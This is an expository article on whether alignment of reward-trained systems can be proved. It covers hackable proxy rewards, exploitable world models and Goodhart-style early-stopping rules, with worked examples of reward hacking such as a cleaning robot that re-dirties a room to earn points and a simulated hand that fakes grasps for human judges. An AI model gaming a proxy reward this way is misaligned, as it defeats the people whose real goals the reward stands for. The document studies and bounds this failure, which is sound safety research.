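# Provable guarantees for the alignment of systems trained on reward signals

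## What a guarantee about a reward-trained system consists of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and changes so that later rewards are higher. Researchers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and developers of language models use a variant called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes RLHF as the predominant approach to aligning language models with human intent.

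The reward stands in for what people want from the system but rarely captures all of it. A guarantee of alignment would be a proof that, under stated conditions, the system behaves acceptably despite this gap. Researchers have proved many theorems about parts of the training process, but whether these imply anything about a finished system depends on how they fit together.

### Rewards, policies and visit counts

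The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability that the system takes each action in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return, and its regret is the value of the best policy minus J(π).

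There is a second way to compute the value, and much of the theory rests on it. Let η(s, a) be the discounted expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

These numbers together form the policy's occupancy measure; Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call them visit counts. Now take the expected reward at step t. It is the sum, over all pairs of state and action, of R(s, a) times the probability of that pair at step t. Multiply by γᵗ, add up all the steps, and collect the terms that belong to the same pair. R(s, a) does not depend on t, so it comes out in front, and what remains behind it is η(s, a). Hence

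J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · η(s, a),

with the sum running over all pairs. This is an inner product of two lists of numbers. One list describes the reward and the other describes the behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that a robot looks after one room, which is either dirty or clean, and at each step it either sweeps or waits. The room is clean at the next step if the robot sweeps, and dirty if it waits, because dust settles. The room starts dirty and γ is 0.9, so the visit counts of any policy add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. People value a clean room at 1 per step and subtract 0.4 for the noise and power of each sweep. The rewards are then −0.4 for sweeping a dirty room, 0 for waiting in one, 0.6 for sweeping a clean room and 1 for waiting in one. Suppose also that the manufacturer, who cannot measure any of this, gives the robot 1 point whenever it sweeps a dirty floor and nothing otherwise.

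| Policy | Dirty, sweep | Dirty, wait | Clean, sweep | Clean, wait | Value to people | Value in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sweep | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Sweep only when dirty | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 2.63 | 5.26 |
| Never sweep | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first row, the value to people is (−0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 9) = 5. The policy in the second row, where the robot lets the room get dirty again so that it can sweep it again, scores higher on the manufacturer's points. That policy has a regret of 2.37 by people's scoring, nearly half of the attainable value.

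The visit counts in the table depend on the room and the policy but not on the reward, so two different rewards can share one table. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) builds on the geometry of these counts. Each policy can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The points for all policies, including those that act at random, fill a convex shape whose corners come from policies without randomness. For the robot, the shape is a triangle. (A fourth policy without randomness, which waits when the room is dirty and sweeps when it is clean, never sees a clean room, so it has the same point as never sweeping.) Every reward is a linear function on that shape, so some corner is always optimal, and changing the reward can move the optimum from one corner to another.

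### Rewards from human judgements

Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so RLHF learns the reward instead. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the procedure into three steps.

The first is to collect judgements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers took posts from the website Reddit, sampled several summaries of each, and asked people which of two summaries was better. The second step is to fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will pick. In the third step the developers train the policy to maximise

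expected score − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The reference policy is the model before reward training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has departed from it. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability for an answer to the reference policy's, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by a coefficient β, which can be very small. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a coefficient of 0.001 and divergences typically below 100, so the penalty was typically below 0.1, and the paper suggests that it may have been unnecessary.

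A language model fits easily into the MDP framework. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats each exchange as a one-step run, with the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action. The visit count of an answer is then the probability of the prompt times the probability that the policy gives that answer to that prompt.

The true reward is the function that scores behaviour as the people concerned would want it scored, and usually nobody has it in full. The proxy reward is the function that training maximises instead, such as the robot's points or the score from a reward model. Human judgement does not eliminate the difference between the two. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a simulated robotic hand from flat images. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight, where it seemed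 to be grasping an object that it had not reached. Reward hacking is a gain in proxy reward that comes with a loss of true reward.

### Property, assumptions and proof

A guarantee consists of a property the system should have, a set of assumptions, and a proof that the property follows from the assumptions. This structure comes from formal methods, the field that proves hardware and software correct. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes its standard form. An engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment and a mathematically stated property, and a program checks whether the property holds. It returns yes, sometimes with a certificate, or no, typically with a counterexample. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the same structure to AI systems in general.

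The proof applies to a model of the environment. If the real environment differs from the model, the theorem is still true but no longer relevant. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend using assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs. For example, a car that must keep a minimum distance from other objects would also track whether the traffic around it still behaves as assumed in the proof.

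For a reward-trained system, the natural property to guarantee is alignment in a narrow sense, either low regret under the true reward or the absence of some specified harm. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) defines the first exactly, calling a policy ε-value aligned if its value from every state is at most ε below the best attainable. A system can have either property without the other. The robot that never sweeps breaks no vases but has the largest regret in the table. Conversely, if a harmful act lowers value by C relative to the best available action, a regret of ε still allows up to ε/C such acts per run, with later acts discounted. For a grave harm, that is acceptable only if the true reward penalizes the harm heavily.

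This definition takes the true reward as given and doesn't address whose reward it is. Brown and colleagues assume one human whose reward function is the ground truth. Actual feedback comes from many people, and the projects that Casper and colleagues surveyed report agreement rates of 63% to 77% between two annotators or between annotators and researchers. Fitting a single reward model to all of them treats the disagreement as noise, so the majority view prevails. A policy could have zero regret under the resulting function and still serve a minority badly, which no theorem about regret would reveal.

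A reward function may also be unable to express what people want, even when they agree. For any single policy there is some reward under which it is optimal. But *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward makes exactly those policies optimal. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies qualify. A reward that makes both of them optimal has to make both actions optimal in each state, so the policies that repeat one action everywhere are optimal too. The result applies to the standard kind of reward, which depends on the current step and not on the history. The problem is not limited to contrived cases. When Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, they found some sets with no suitable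 reward in nearly every setting they tried.

### Kinds of guarantee

Theorems about the same property can differ greatly in strength. A worst-case guarantee covers every member of a stated set. The definition by Brown and colleagues is worst-case over states, since a single state with a shortfall above ε violates it, but for each state it averages over the possible runs.

A high-probability guarantee can fail when the data happen to be misleading. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, learned from n human comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, a cautious way of choosing the policy has regret of the order of √((d + log(1/δ))/n). The theorem gives no bound for the remaining cases, which have probability at most δ. Halving the bound takes four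 times as many comparisons.

An average-case guarantee bounds a mean. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) gives a bound on the regret of the best policy that a basic training method finds within T updates. Averaged over the starting states used in training, this regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. A starting state that occurs once in a thousand runs could have a regret a thousand times the average without violating such a bound.

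An asymptotic guarantee describes only the limit. Another method in the same survey, softmax policy gradient, reaches the optimal policy as the number of updates goes to infinity. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) strengthened this result by showing that the error falls like 1/t after t updates. But the constant in front depends on the environment, and it can be so large that the 1/t rate is no assurance of convergence in a practical amount of time. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs an MDP with only three actions where this happens, even with exact gradients and a favourable start. The number of updates needed to bring the error down to 0.15 in this MDP is at least the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ).

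### The chain from reward to behaviour

Five links connect what people want to what a system does. The first is the proxy reward, where the question is whether raising it can lower the true reward. The second is the learned reward, which adds its own errors when the proxy is learned from judgements. The third is the policy that optimisation yields, and theorems about it mostly concern the best policy, or the best one within some distance of a reference policy. The fourth is the network that developers actually get from gradient descent, which may not be the policy in the theorem. The fifth is the finished system in use, with inputs and users that training did not include.

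A theorem about one link helps with the next only if its conclusion supplies what the next theorem assumes. Zhu and colleagues give the clearest example of a failure. They show that the standard way of fitting a reward converges to the true reward as the number of comparisons, n, grows. But in some cases, the policy that always picks the top-scoring answer has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The convergence theorem measures error along the differences that the human labellers compared, so an answer that rarely appeared in the comparisons can have an inflated score, and a policy that maximises the score will pick that answer. The cautious method mentioned above fixes this by lowering the scores of answers that the data represent poorly. It needs an assumption about coverage, the degree to which the data include the behaviour that the optimised policy will show.

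Sometimes a guarantee does carry over from training to deployment, with a weaker bound that can be calculated. Cen and Chi note that average regret over the starting states met in deployment is at most the average regret in training multiplied by the largest ratio between a state's frequency as a start in deployment and its frequency as a start in training. Suppose average regret in training was 0.01 and one in a thousand training runs began in a certain state, but users always begin there. The bound is then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a regret above 10 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. This is a mild case, because only the starting states have changed and the environment has stayed the same.

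Other fields that assemble systems from learned parts have the same difficulty. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, concludes that the model's predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors at one stage can spread into later decisions. Digital circuit design has theories of how to combine verified components, but Seshia and colleagues observed in the 2017 revision of their paper that AI-based systems had no such theory. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists building systems from smaller verified components as a research direction.

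## When no increase in a proxy reward can lower the true reward

The ideal guarantee is that no policy change that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward, however training proceeds. Skalse and colleagues defined this property exactly and proved that almost no useful proxy has it.

### Hackable and unhackable pairs

Take two reward functions, an environment and a set of policies, and write J₁ and J₂ for the values under the two rewards. The pair of rewards is hackable on that set if it contains two policies π and π′ with

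J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. A pair can still be unhackable if a change of policy raises one value and leaves the other unchanged. The definition is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which reward is the proxy. For the sweeping robot, people's reward and the manufacturer's points form a hackable pair, because switching from constant sweeping to sweeping only when the floor is dirty raises the points and lowers the value to people.

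Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. One reward may be trivial on the set of policies, meaning that it gives them all the same value, so there is no ranking to reverse. Or the two rewards may be equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other pairs are unhackable, such as a true reward and a proxy that leaves out some of its detail but is still safe to maximise.

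Their example is a household robot with three rooms to clean: attic, bedroom and kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, a reward assigns a number to each room, and the value of a policy is the sum of the numbers for the chosen rooms. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1].

| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
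| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 1, 0], which assigns no value to the kitchen, is unhackable because whenever it ranks one row above another, the first row's true value is at least as high as the second's. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it ranks the attic alone, which has a true value of 1, above the bedroom and kitchen together, which have a true value of 2.

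Rounding off differences can also work or fail. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each room is unhackable. If the kitchen's true reward is 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone (3). Skalse and colleagues suggest the intuition that a proxy can safely leave out details if together they matter less than any detail it keeps, but this can fail too. If the true rewards are 3, 3.5 and 1, the kitchen matters least, yet a proxy that changes only the kitchen's reward, to 0, ranks the bedroom alone (true value 3.5) above the attic and kitchen together (4).

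Simplification is a narrower relation. A proxy simplifies the true reward if it gives equal value to some policies that the true reward ranks differently, keeps every existing tie, and never reverses the order of two policies. For the true reward [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is a simplification. For the true reward [1, 1, 1], the proxy [1, 1, 0] is not, because it gives the attic and the kitchen different values when their true values are equal.

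### Why the safe proxies disappear

The table covers only policies without randomness, but the robot might also be allowed to toss a coin. One policy cleans only the kitchen, for a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0 under [1, 1, 0]. Another cleans the attic if the coin lands heads and otherwise does nothing, so its expected true and proxy values are both 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy that looked safe in the table is hackable once random policies are allowed.

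Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set. This means that for some policy in the set, one can change all the action probabilities slightly, in any combination, without leaving the set. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable must be equivalent.

The reason is that value is linear in the visit counts. If a change of policy alters the visit counts by v, the two values change by the inner products R₁·v and R₂·v. Starting from a policy inside the open set, small changes in the action probabilities can move the visit counts a little way in every direction that the environment allows. Let u₁ be the direction, of length 1, in which J₁ rises fastest, and u₂ the direction in which J₂ does. Both exist because neither reward is trivial. If they differ, take a small step along v = u₁ − u₂. The change in J₁ is then proportional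 to

u₁·v = 1 − u₁·u₂,

which is positive, because the inner product of two different directions of length 1 is below 1. The change in J₂ is proportional to u₂·v = u₁·u₂ − 1, which is negative. One value goes up and the other goes down, so the pair is hackable. The only way out is u₁ = u₂. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so in that case the two rewards rank all policies alike, including those far from the starting point.

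Skalse and colleagues show that the problem doesn't depend on absurd policies that no competent training method would produce. The theorem still applies when the policies are limited to those within ε of the best value, for any ε above 0, or to those that choose one action in each state with at least some fixed probability below 1. It applies because each of these sets contains an open set.

Equivalent rewards can look quite different, so equivalence is a less strict requirement than it sounds. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first is multiplying the reward by a positive constant. The second is S′-redistribution, defined in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which moves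 reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. The third is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward of every step. Over a run, these added terms cancel except for −Φ(starting state), so the values of all policies shift by the same amount.

Potential shaping would have helped the manufacturer of the sweeping robot. Let Φ be 1 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one. Each sweep then gains 0.9, because it makes the next state clean, and each step that begins in a clean room loses 1. In a dirty room, people's reward for sweeping changes from −0.4 to 0.5, and their reward for waiting stays at 0. In a clean room, the reward for sweeping changes from 0.6 to 0.5, and the reward for waiting changes from 1 to 0. Every sweep now earns 0.5 and every wait earns 0, so a count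 of sweeps would have been a perfect proxy, with no need for a dirt sensor. This works only because dust settles at every step in this room. To see that it works, somebody would have to know that as well as what people value.

Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward for a narrow task is a proxy for a broader reward that reflects human values as a whole, and that the two will invariably be hackable. The theorem therefore counts against the common hope that a developer can reward a narrow task and leave out the rest of human values.

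It is less clear how far the theorem applies in practice. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. It also requires the set of policies to contain an open set. If a network has fewer weights than the environment has free action probabilities, it can produce only a thin slice of all policies, which contains no open set. Language models are in this position, since the possible answers far outnumber the weights. Skalse and colleagues give examples for thin infinite sets but no general rule. Suppose policies A, B and C have true values in descending order, and a proxy ties B with C below A. On the set made of A and all mixtures of B with C, the proxy is a simplification. Adding the mixtures of A with C makes it hackable, because C mixed with a little of A scores above B on the proxy but can still be worse than B. So a thin set may avoid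 the theorem's conclusion, but is not guaranteed to.

### Finite sets of policies

However, Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies in a finite environment, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. This is because the true reward can be changed gradually into its negative, which ranks all policies in reverse. Some pair of policies must be the first to change order, and the two are tied just before they do. The reward at that point ties policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it does not reverse the order of any pair.

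Skalse and colleagues stated the theorem for any set containing at least two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that this condition is too weak. If the visit counts of all the policies lie on one straight line, every reward ranks the policies in one order, ranks them in the reverse order, or ties them all. A proxy that ties two policies with different visit counts therefore ties all of them, which makes it trivial. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, so the original theorem fails for any set of two. The theorem holds if the visit counts are not collinear, which requires at least three policies. This added condition is easy to meet.

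The theorem is of little use to a designer, though. The construction begins with the true reward, and a designer who had that wouldn't need a proxy. Checking a proxy obtained another way requires comparing how it and the true reward rank every pair of policies, and an environment with 20 states and two actions has over a million deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule to replace this check, even for the cleaning robot.

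A designer also cannot freely choose which distinctions between policies to drop. One worked example is an environment with two states and two actions, where the action determines the next state. It has four deterministic policies, which can be ranked in 24 orders, but only 12 of those orders can be produced by a reward. For one of the 12, some reward safely ties the two worst policies, but no reward safely ties the middle two. A policy that learns by small adjustments to its action probabilities also passes through random policies, which are outside the finite set.

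A guarantee for a finite set of policies can also cover very little. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a hand-written proxy, correct the proxy using human comparisons of the policy's runs with those of a reference policy, and repeat. Once the trained policy stops changing, the repaired proxy and the true reward are provably unhackable on the set containing only the trained and reference policies. This means only that the trained policy is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes error-free comparisons that reflect regret and cover every pair of runs the two policies can produce.

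The experiments used noisy simulated labels, so they fall outside that assumption. The method still beat the reference policy in all four test environments, which included traffic control and pandemic lockdowns. In the insulin dosing environment, however, the policy eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward ran longer than it had during the repair process. The longer training had produced a policy that was not one of the two.

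### Errors in the world model

So far, the environment has been fixed and only the reward has been wrong. Some systems also learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and train their policy on predicted runs instead of real ones. *RENEW* (2026) describes how this can lead to model exploitation, where the policy learns to reach transitions that the model gets wrong and collects high returns there that do not carry over to the real environment.

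*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitability by analogy with hackability, except that the reward stays fixed and the transition probabilities vary. Two transition models are exploitable on a set of policies if one policy has a higher value than another under the first model and a lower value under the second. If one of the models is the real environment, switching to a policy with a higher predicted value can lower the actual value.

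The inevitability result also holds for transition models. Any two that are non-trivial and not equivalent are exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set. Such sets again include the near-optimal and the nearly deterministic policies. The proof has to be different, because value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. Value is still a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so it has a well-defined gradient at every policy that gives each action a positive probability. If the gradients of the two values point in different directions at any policy in the open set, the argument with u₁ − u₂ works there for a small enough step. If the directions agree throughout the open set, they agree over all policies, because a ratio of polynomials is determined by its values on any open set, and so the models are equivalent. The theorem of Skalse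 and colleagues is a special case.

The existence theorem for finite policy sets does not carry over to transition models. Any reward can be negated, but a transition model consists of probabilities and has no negative, so there may be no path from one ranking to its reverse. The paper's counterexample has two states, two actions, and a reward of 1 for the right action in each state. One policy always takes the right action, one takes it in only one of the states, and one never takes it. Under every transition model, these policies rank in that order, from best to worst. All transition models are therefore equivalent on this set, so no pair is both unexploitable and non-equivalent.

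This failure of the theorem is harmless, because no world model, however bad, can mislead anyone about the order of these three policies. The counterexample removes the guarantee that a safe imperfect model always exists, but it does not show that exploitation is inevitable on finite sets. The paper leaves open which conditions would restore the guarantee.

The paper then relaxes the definition. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about the order of two policies and the difference in value is more than ε under each of them. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the transition probabilities, measured as the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) at the worst pair of state and action. Write h = 1/(1 − γ) for the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. A known result, the simulation lemma in its sharpest form,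 bounds the difference between the values of any one policy under the two models by

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

A disagreement of more than ε on both sides requires the two policies' errors to add up to more than 2ε, and each error is at most B. So if B ≤ ε, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

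With a model error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.1, H is about 3.7 steps. With the same model error and γ = 0.9, values cannot exceed 10 and disagreements cannot exceed 0.83. At γ = 0.99, values can reach 100 and the bound on disagreements is about 50, half the range. The paper also gives a rougher rule that planning is safe while h stays below √(ε/δ).

The formula cannot be improved without further assumptions, because the paper constructs a pair of models that attains it. For other pairs it can be very pessimistic. Using a computer search, the researchers found an exploitable pair at γ = 0.9 whose largest disagreement was 0.66, while the bound was 8.79. The greater obstacle to using the formula is that δ is the worst-case error, not the average. If the environment and the model are both deterministic and the model is wrong about a single transition, δ is 1 and the safe horizon drops to 1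 + ε, hardly more than one step. This can happen even when the model's predictions are good on average, which is what developers usually measure.

### Is the definition too strict?

A proxy is not unhackable if even one change of policy would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, even if the loss is tiny or training would never come near that change. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call this requirement "clearly too restrictive" and prefer a definition based on the correlation between proxy and true reward. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the requirement arguably too strict.

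They chose a property that covers every pair of policies because nobody can predict the path that optimisation takes. Training often ends at policies that are not optimal even for the proxy, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply. Improvements can also come suddenly. They mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. They also cite experiments in which the true reward first rose with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. If any policy might come next, only a property that holds for every pair gives assurance.

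This is a good reason not to exclude policies in advance, but it doesn't justify counting tiny losses, which stay tiny however unpredictable the path. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on such losses, since it needs only a small step, and it gives no lower bound on the harm. Skalse and colleagues suggest a version that ignores reversals that lower the true reward by less than some ε. Such a guarantee is easy to get if the proxy is never off by more than c in any state and action. A policy's proxy and true values then differ by at most c/(1 − γ), so a change that raises the proxy value can lower the true value by at most 2c/(1 − γ). But Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. Like the safe horizon, the relaxed guarantee depends on a worst-case error that is seldom small or known.

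The definition's symmetry is harder to defend. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, because moving from that policy to ordinary dishwashing raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. No training run will start from a policy that solves climate change, and Skalse and colleagues concede the point for such complex behaviour. They do not concede it for simple behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward, because training could find that behaviour early, and developers might learn to trust the proxy before the true reward falls.

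Skalse and colleagues accept that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Training favours changes that raise the proxy, and if the angle between u₁ and u₂ is below 90 degrees, a small step along u₂, where the proxy rises fastest, raises the true reward too. A proxy one degree off the true reward is hackable by Theorem 1, but a method that took such steps would do no harm until it reached the edge of the set of possible visit counts, where the curves associated with Goodhart's law can turn downwards. Their theorem does rule out a safety proof that rests on the proxy alone, unless the proxy is equivalent to the true reward. For any other proxy, the proof has to limit either the policies that training can reach or the way it moves among them.

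## How long a proxy reward can be optimised before the true reward falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski and colleagues give the example of exam results, which track what students know until the incentive to do well is strong enough for some of them to cheat. If the law holds in reinforcement learning, the true reward rises with the proxy at first, peaks, and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. A developer could then still benefit from a hackable proxy by stopping training before the fall. Karwowski and colleagues used the geometry of visit counts to explain this pattern and to derive a stopping point that provably comes before the fall.

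### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

The visit counts of all policies fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces that may have many dimensions. Visits to a state must match the visits to the states that lead there, which confines the polytope to a flat space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, for |S| states and |A| actions. Counts also cannot be negative, so the polytope's faces are where the count for some action in some state is zero.

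A reward is a direction in the space of visit counts. Changing the policy moves the counts only within the flat space, so only the part of the reward that lies in that space can affect how policies rank. This part is called the projected reward, and the projected angle between two rewards is the angle between their projected rewards. If that angle is 0°, the two rewards are equivalent.

Suppose training follows steepest ascent, which always moves the counts in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, that direction is the projected proxy itself, and the true reward rises too if the projected angle is below 90°. When the path reaches a face, it must turn, because going straight on would make some count negative. The fastest direction still available runs along the face and makes a larger angle with the proxy than the first direction did. It may therefore make an angle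 of more than 90° with the true reward, in which case the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. The path may turn again at other faces. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases along the path, so each new direction is at least as far from the proxy as the last, and the risk that the true reward falls grows.

The sweeping robot does this if its manufacturer improves the points a little, to 1 for sweeping a dirty floor and 0.4 for sweeping a clean one. The projected angle between the points and people's reward is then about 43°. Training starts with a robot that chooses its action by coin toss at every step.

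| Stage of training | Sweeps when dirty | Sweeps when clean | Value in points | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 3.65 | 2.50 |
| Path reaches a face | 100% | 46% | 5.06 | 3.37 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 5.26 | 2.63 |

On the first stretch, the robot learns to sweep whenever the room is dirty. At the face, it never waits in a dirty room, and only its behaviour in a clean room can still change. Sweeping a dirty floor every second step earns more points than sweeping a clean floor every step, so the robot stops sweeping clean floors and people lose most of what they had gained.

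### A stopping rule with a proof

Let θ be an upper bound, below 90°, on the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward. Write P for the projected proxy, ‖P‖ for its length, and J for value under the proxy. Suppose a training step changes policy A, with visit counts η_A, into policy B, with visit counts η_B. The true reward cannot fall in this step if

[J(B) − J(A)] / ‖η_B − η_A‖ ≥ sin(θ) · ‖P‖.

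The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. It equals ‖P‖ times the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the step, so the condition requires that angle to be at most 90° − θ. The true reward is at most θ from the proxy, so it is at most 90° from the step, which means the step does not lower it. Conversely, if the step fails the condition, tilting the proxy by θ away from the step gives a possible true reward that the step would lower.

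When θ = 20°, sin θ is 0.34, so training can safely continue as long as each step increases the proxy reward at 34% or more of the fastest possible rate, which is the rate on the first stretch of training. When θ = 5°, a rate of 9% is enough. When θ = 60°, the rate has to stay at or above 87%, and almost any change of direction ends the run.

The stopping rule is to keep the first policy whose next step would have a rate below the threshold. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, but the corollary that states the rule is correct. If the rate never increases along the path, as with steepest ascent, this policy also has the best worst-case value of any policy on the path. The worst case is taken over every true reward of a given size within θ of the proxy. If the rate sometimes increases, the rule may stop earlier than necessary, but it still prevents the true reward from falling.

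When the sweeping robot's path turns at the face, the rate drops to 14% of its initial value. With the correct bound of 43°, the threshold is 68%, so training stops there, where the robot's value to people is 3.37. A manufacturer who wrongly assumed 20° would stop at the same place by luck. One who assumed 5° would train to the end and lose as much as with no rule, and Karwowski and colleagues warn of this danger when the assumed bound is too small. Even the correctly stopped robot falls well short of the value of 5 that constant sweeping would bring. The theorem guarantees that the true reward won't go down, which is weaker than guaranteeing low regret.

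### What stopping early costs

To find out how often the true reward rises and then falls, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments of several types: square grids up to 14 cells wide, grids with a cliff edge, trees, and random MDPs with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to make ten proxies increasingly far from it. They then optimised each proxy at many strengths, from nearly random behaviour to nearly optimal. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting data points. The falls tended to be larger and to begin earlier when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was larger. The number of states made no significant difference.

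The 19.3% rate is for randomly drawn rewards. Developers don't choose their proxies at random, and their training methods search far larger spaces for high scores, so the rate for real systems could be much lower or much higher.

With the stopping rule, the true reward did not fall in any run. However, stopping early lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. The average loss was lowest in the random MDPs, where the median was close to zero, and highest in the grids with a cliff. Some runs lost all of the true reward, while others gained true reward by stopping early. Some loss is expected because the rule stops as soon as a single reward within θ of the proxy would fall, even if nearly all the others would rise. About four runs in five had no fall to prevent, so the rule makes most sense where a fall would do serious harm.

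The researchers could compute the angle between the proxy and true rewards exactly because they had generated both. Nobody training a real system on a proxy can do this, because they do not have the true reward to compare it with.

### The angle and the visit counts in large models

The rule needs two inputs, a bound on the angle θ and the visit counts of successive policies. Karwowski and colleagues suggest deriving the bound from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from comparing the proxy with expensive expert judgements. They also describe a procedure that gets better information about the true reward from an expert whenever the rule would stop optimisation, then continues with the improved proxy. This procedure provably ends at the best policy if the expert's answers come with valid bounds on θ that shrink to zero.

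Later work has mostly estimated a substitute for the projected angle. Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. This correlation is also the cosine of an angle, but it weights each state and action by how often the reference policy visits it. Anyone who can score a sample of behaviour with the true reward can estimate the correlation. The projected angle is unweighted, so for a language model it would count every possible string equally. Nearly all strings are gibberish, so the angle would be a poor measure of how well a reward model scores sensible answers.

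The weights also limit what a correlation can guarantee, because a proxy can correlate highly with the true reward and still be wrong about anything the reference policy rarely does. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes as long as the cars behaved like human drivers. The optimised policy parked cars on the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely, and the true reward fell far below its level under the reference policy. A high correlation therefore doesn't provide the θ that the stopping theorem needs. The proofs that start from correlation add a penalty for departing from the reference policy.

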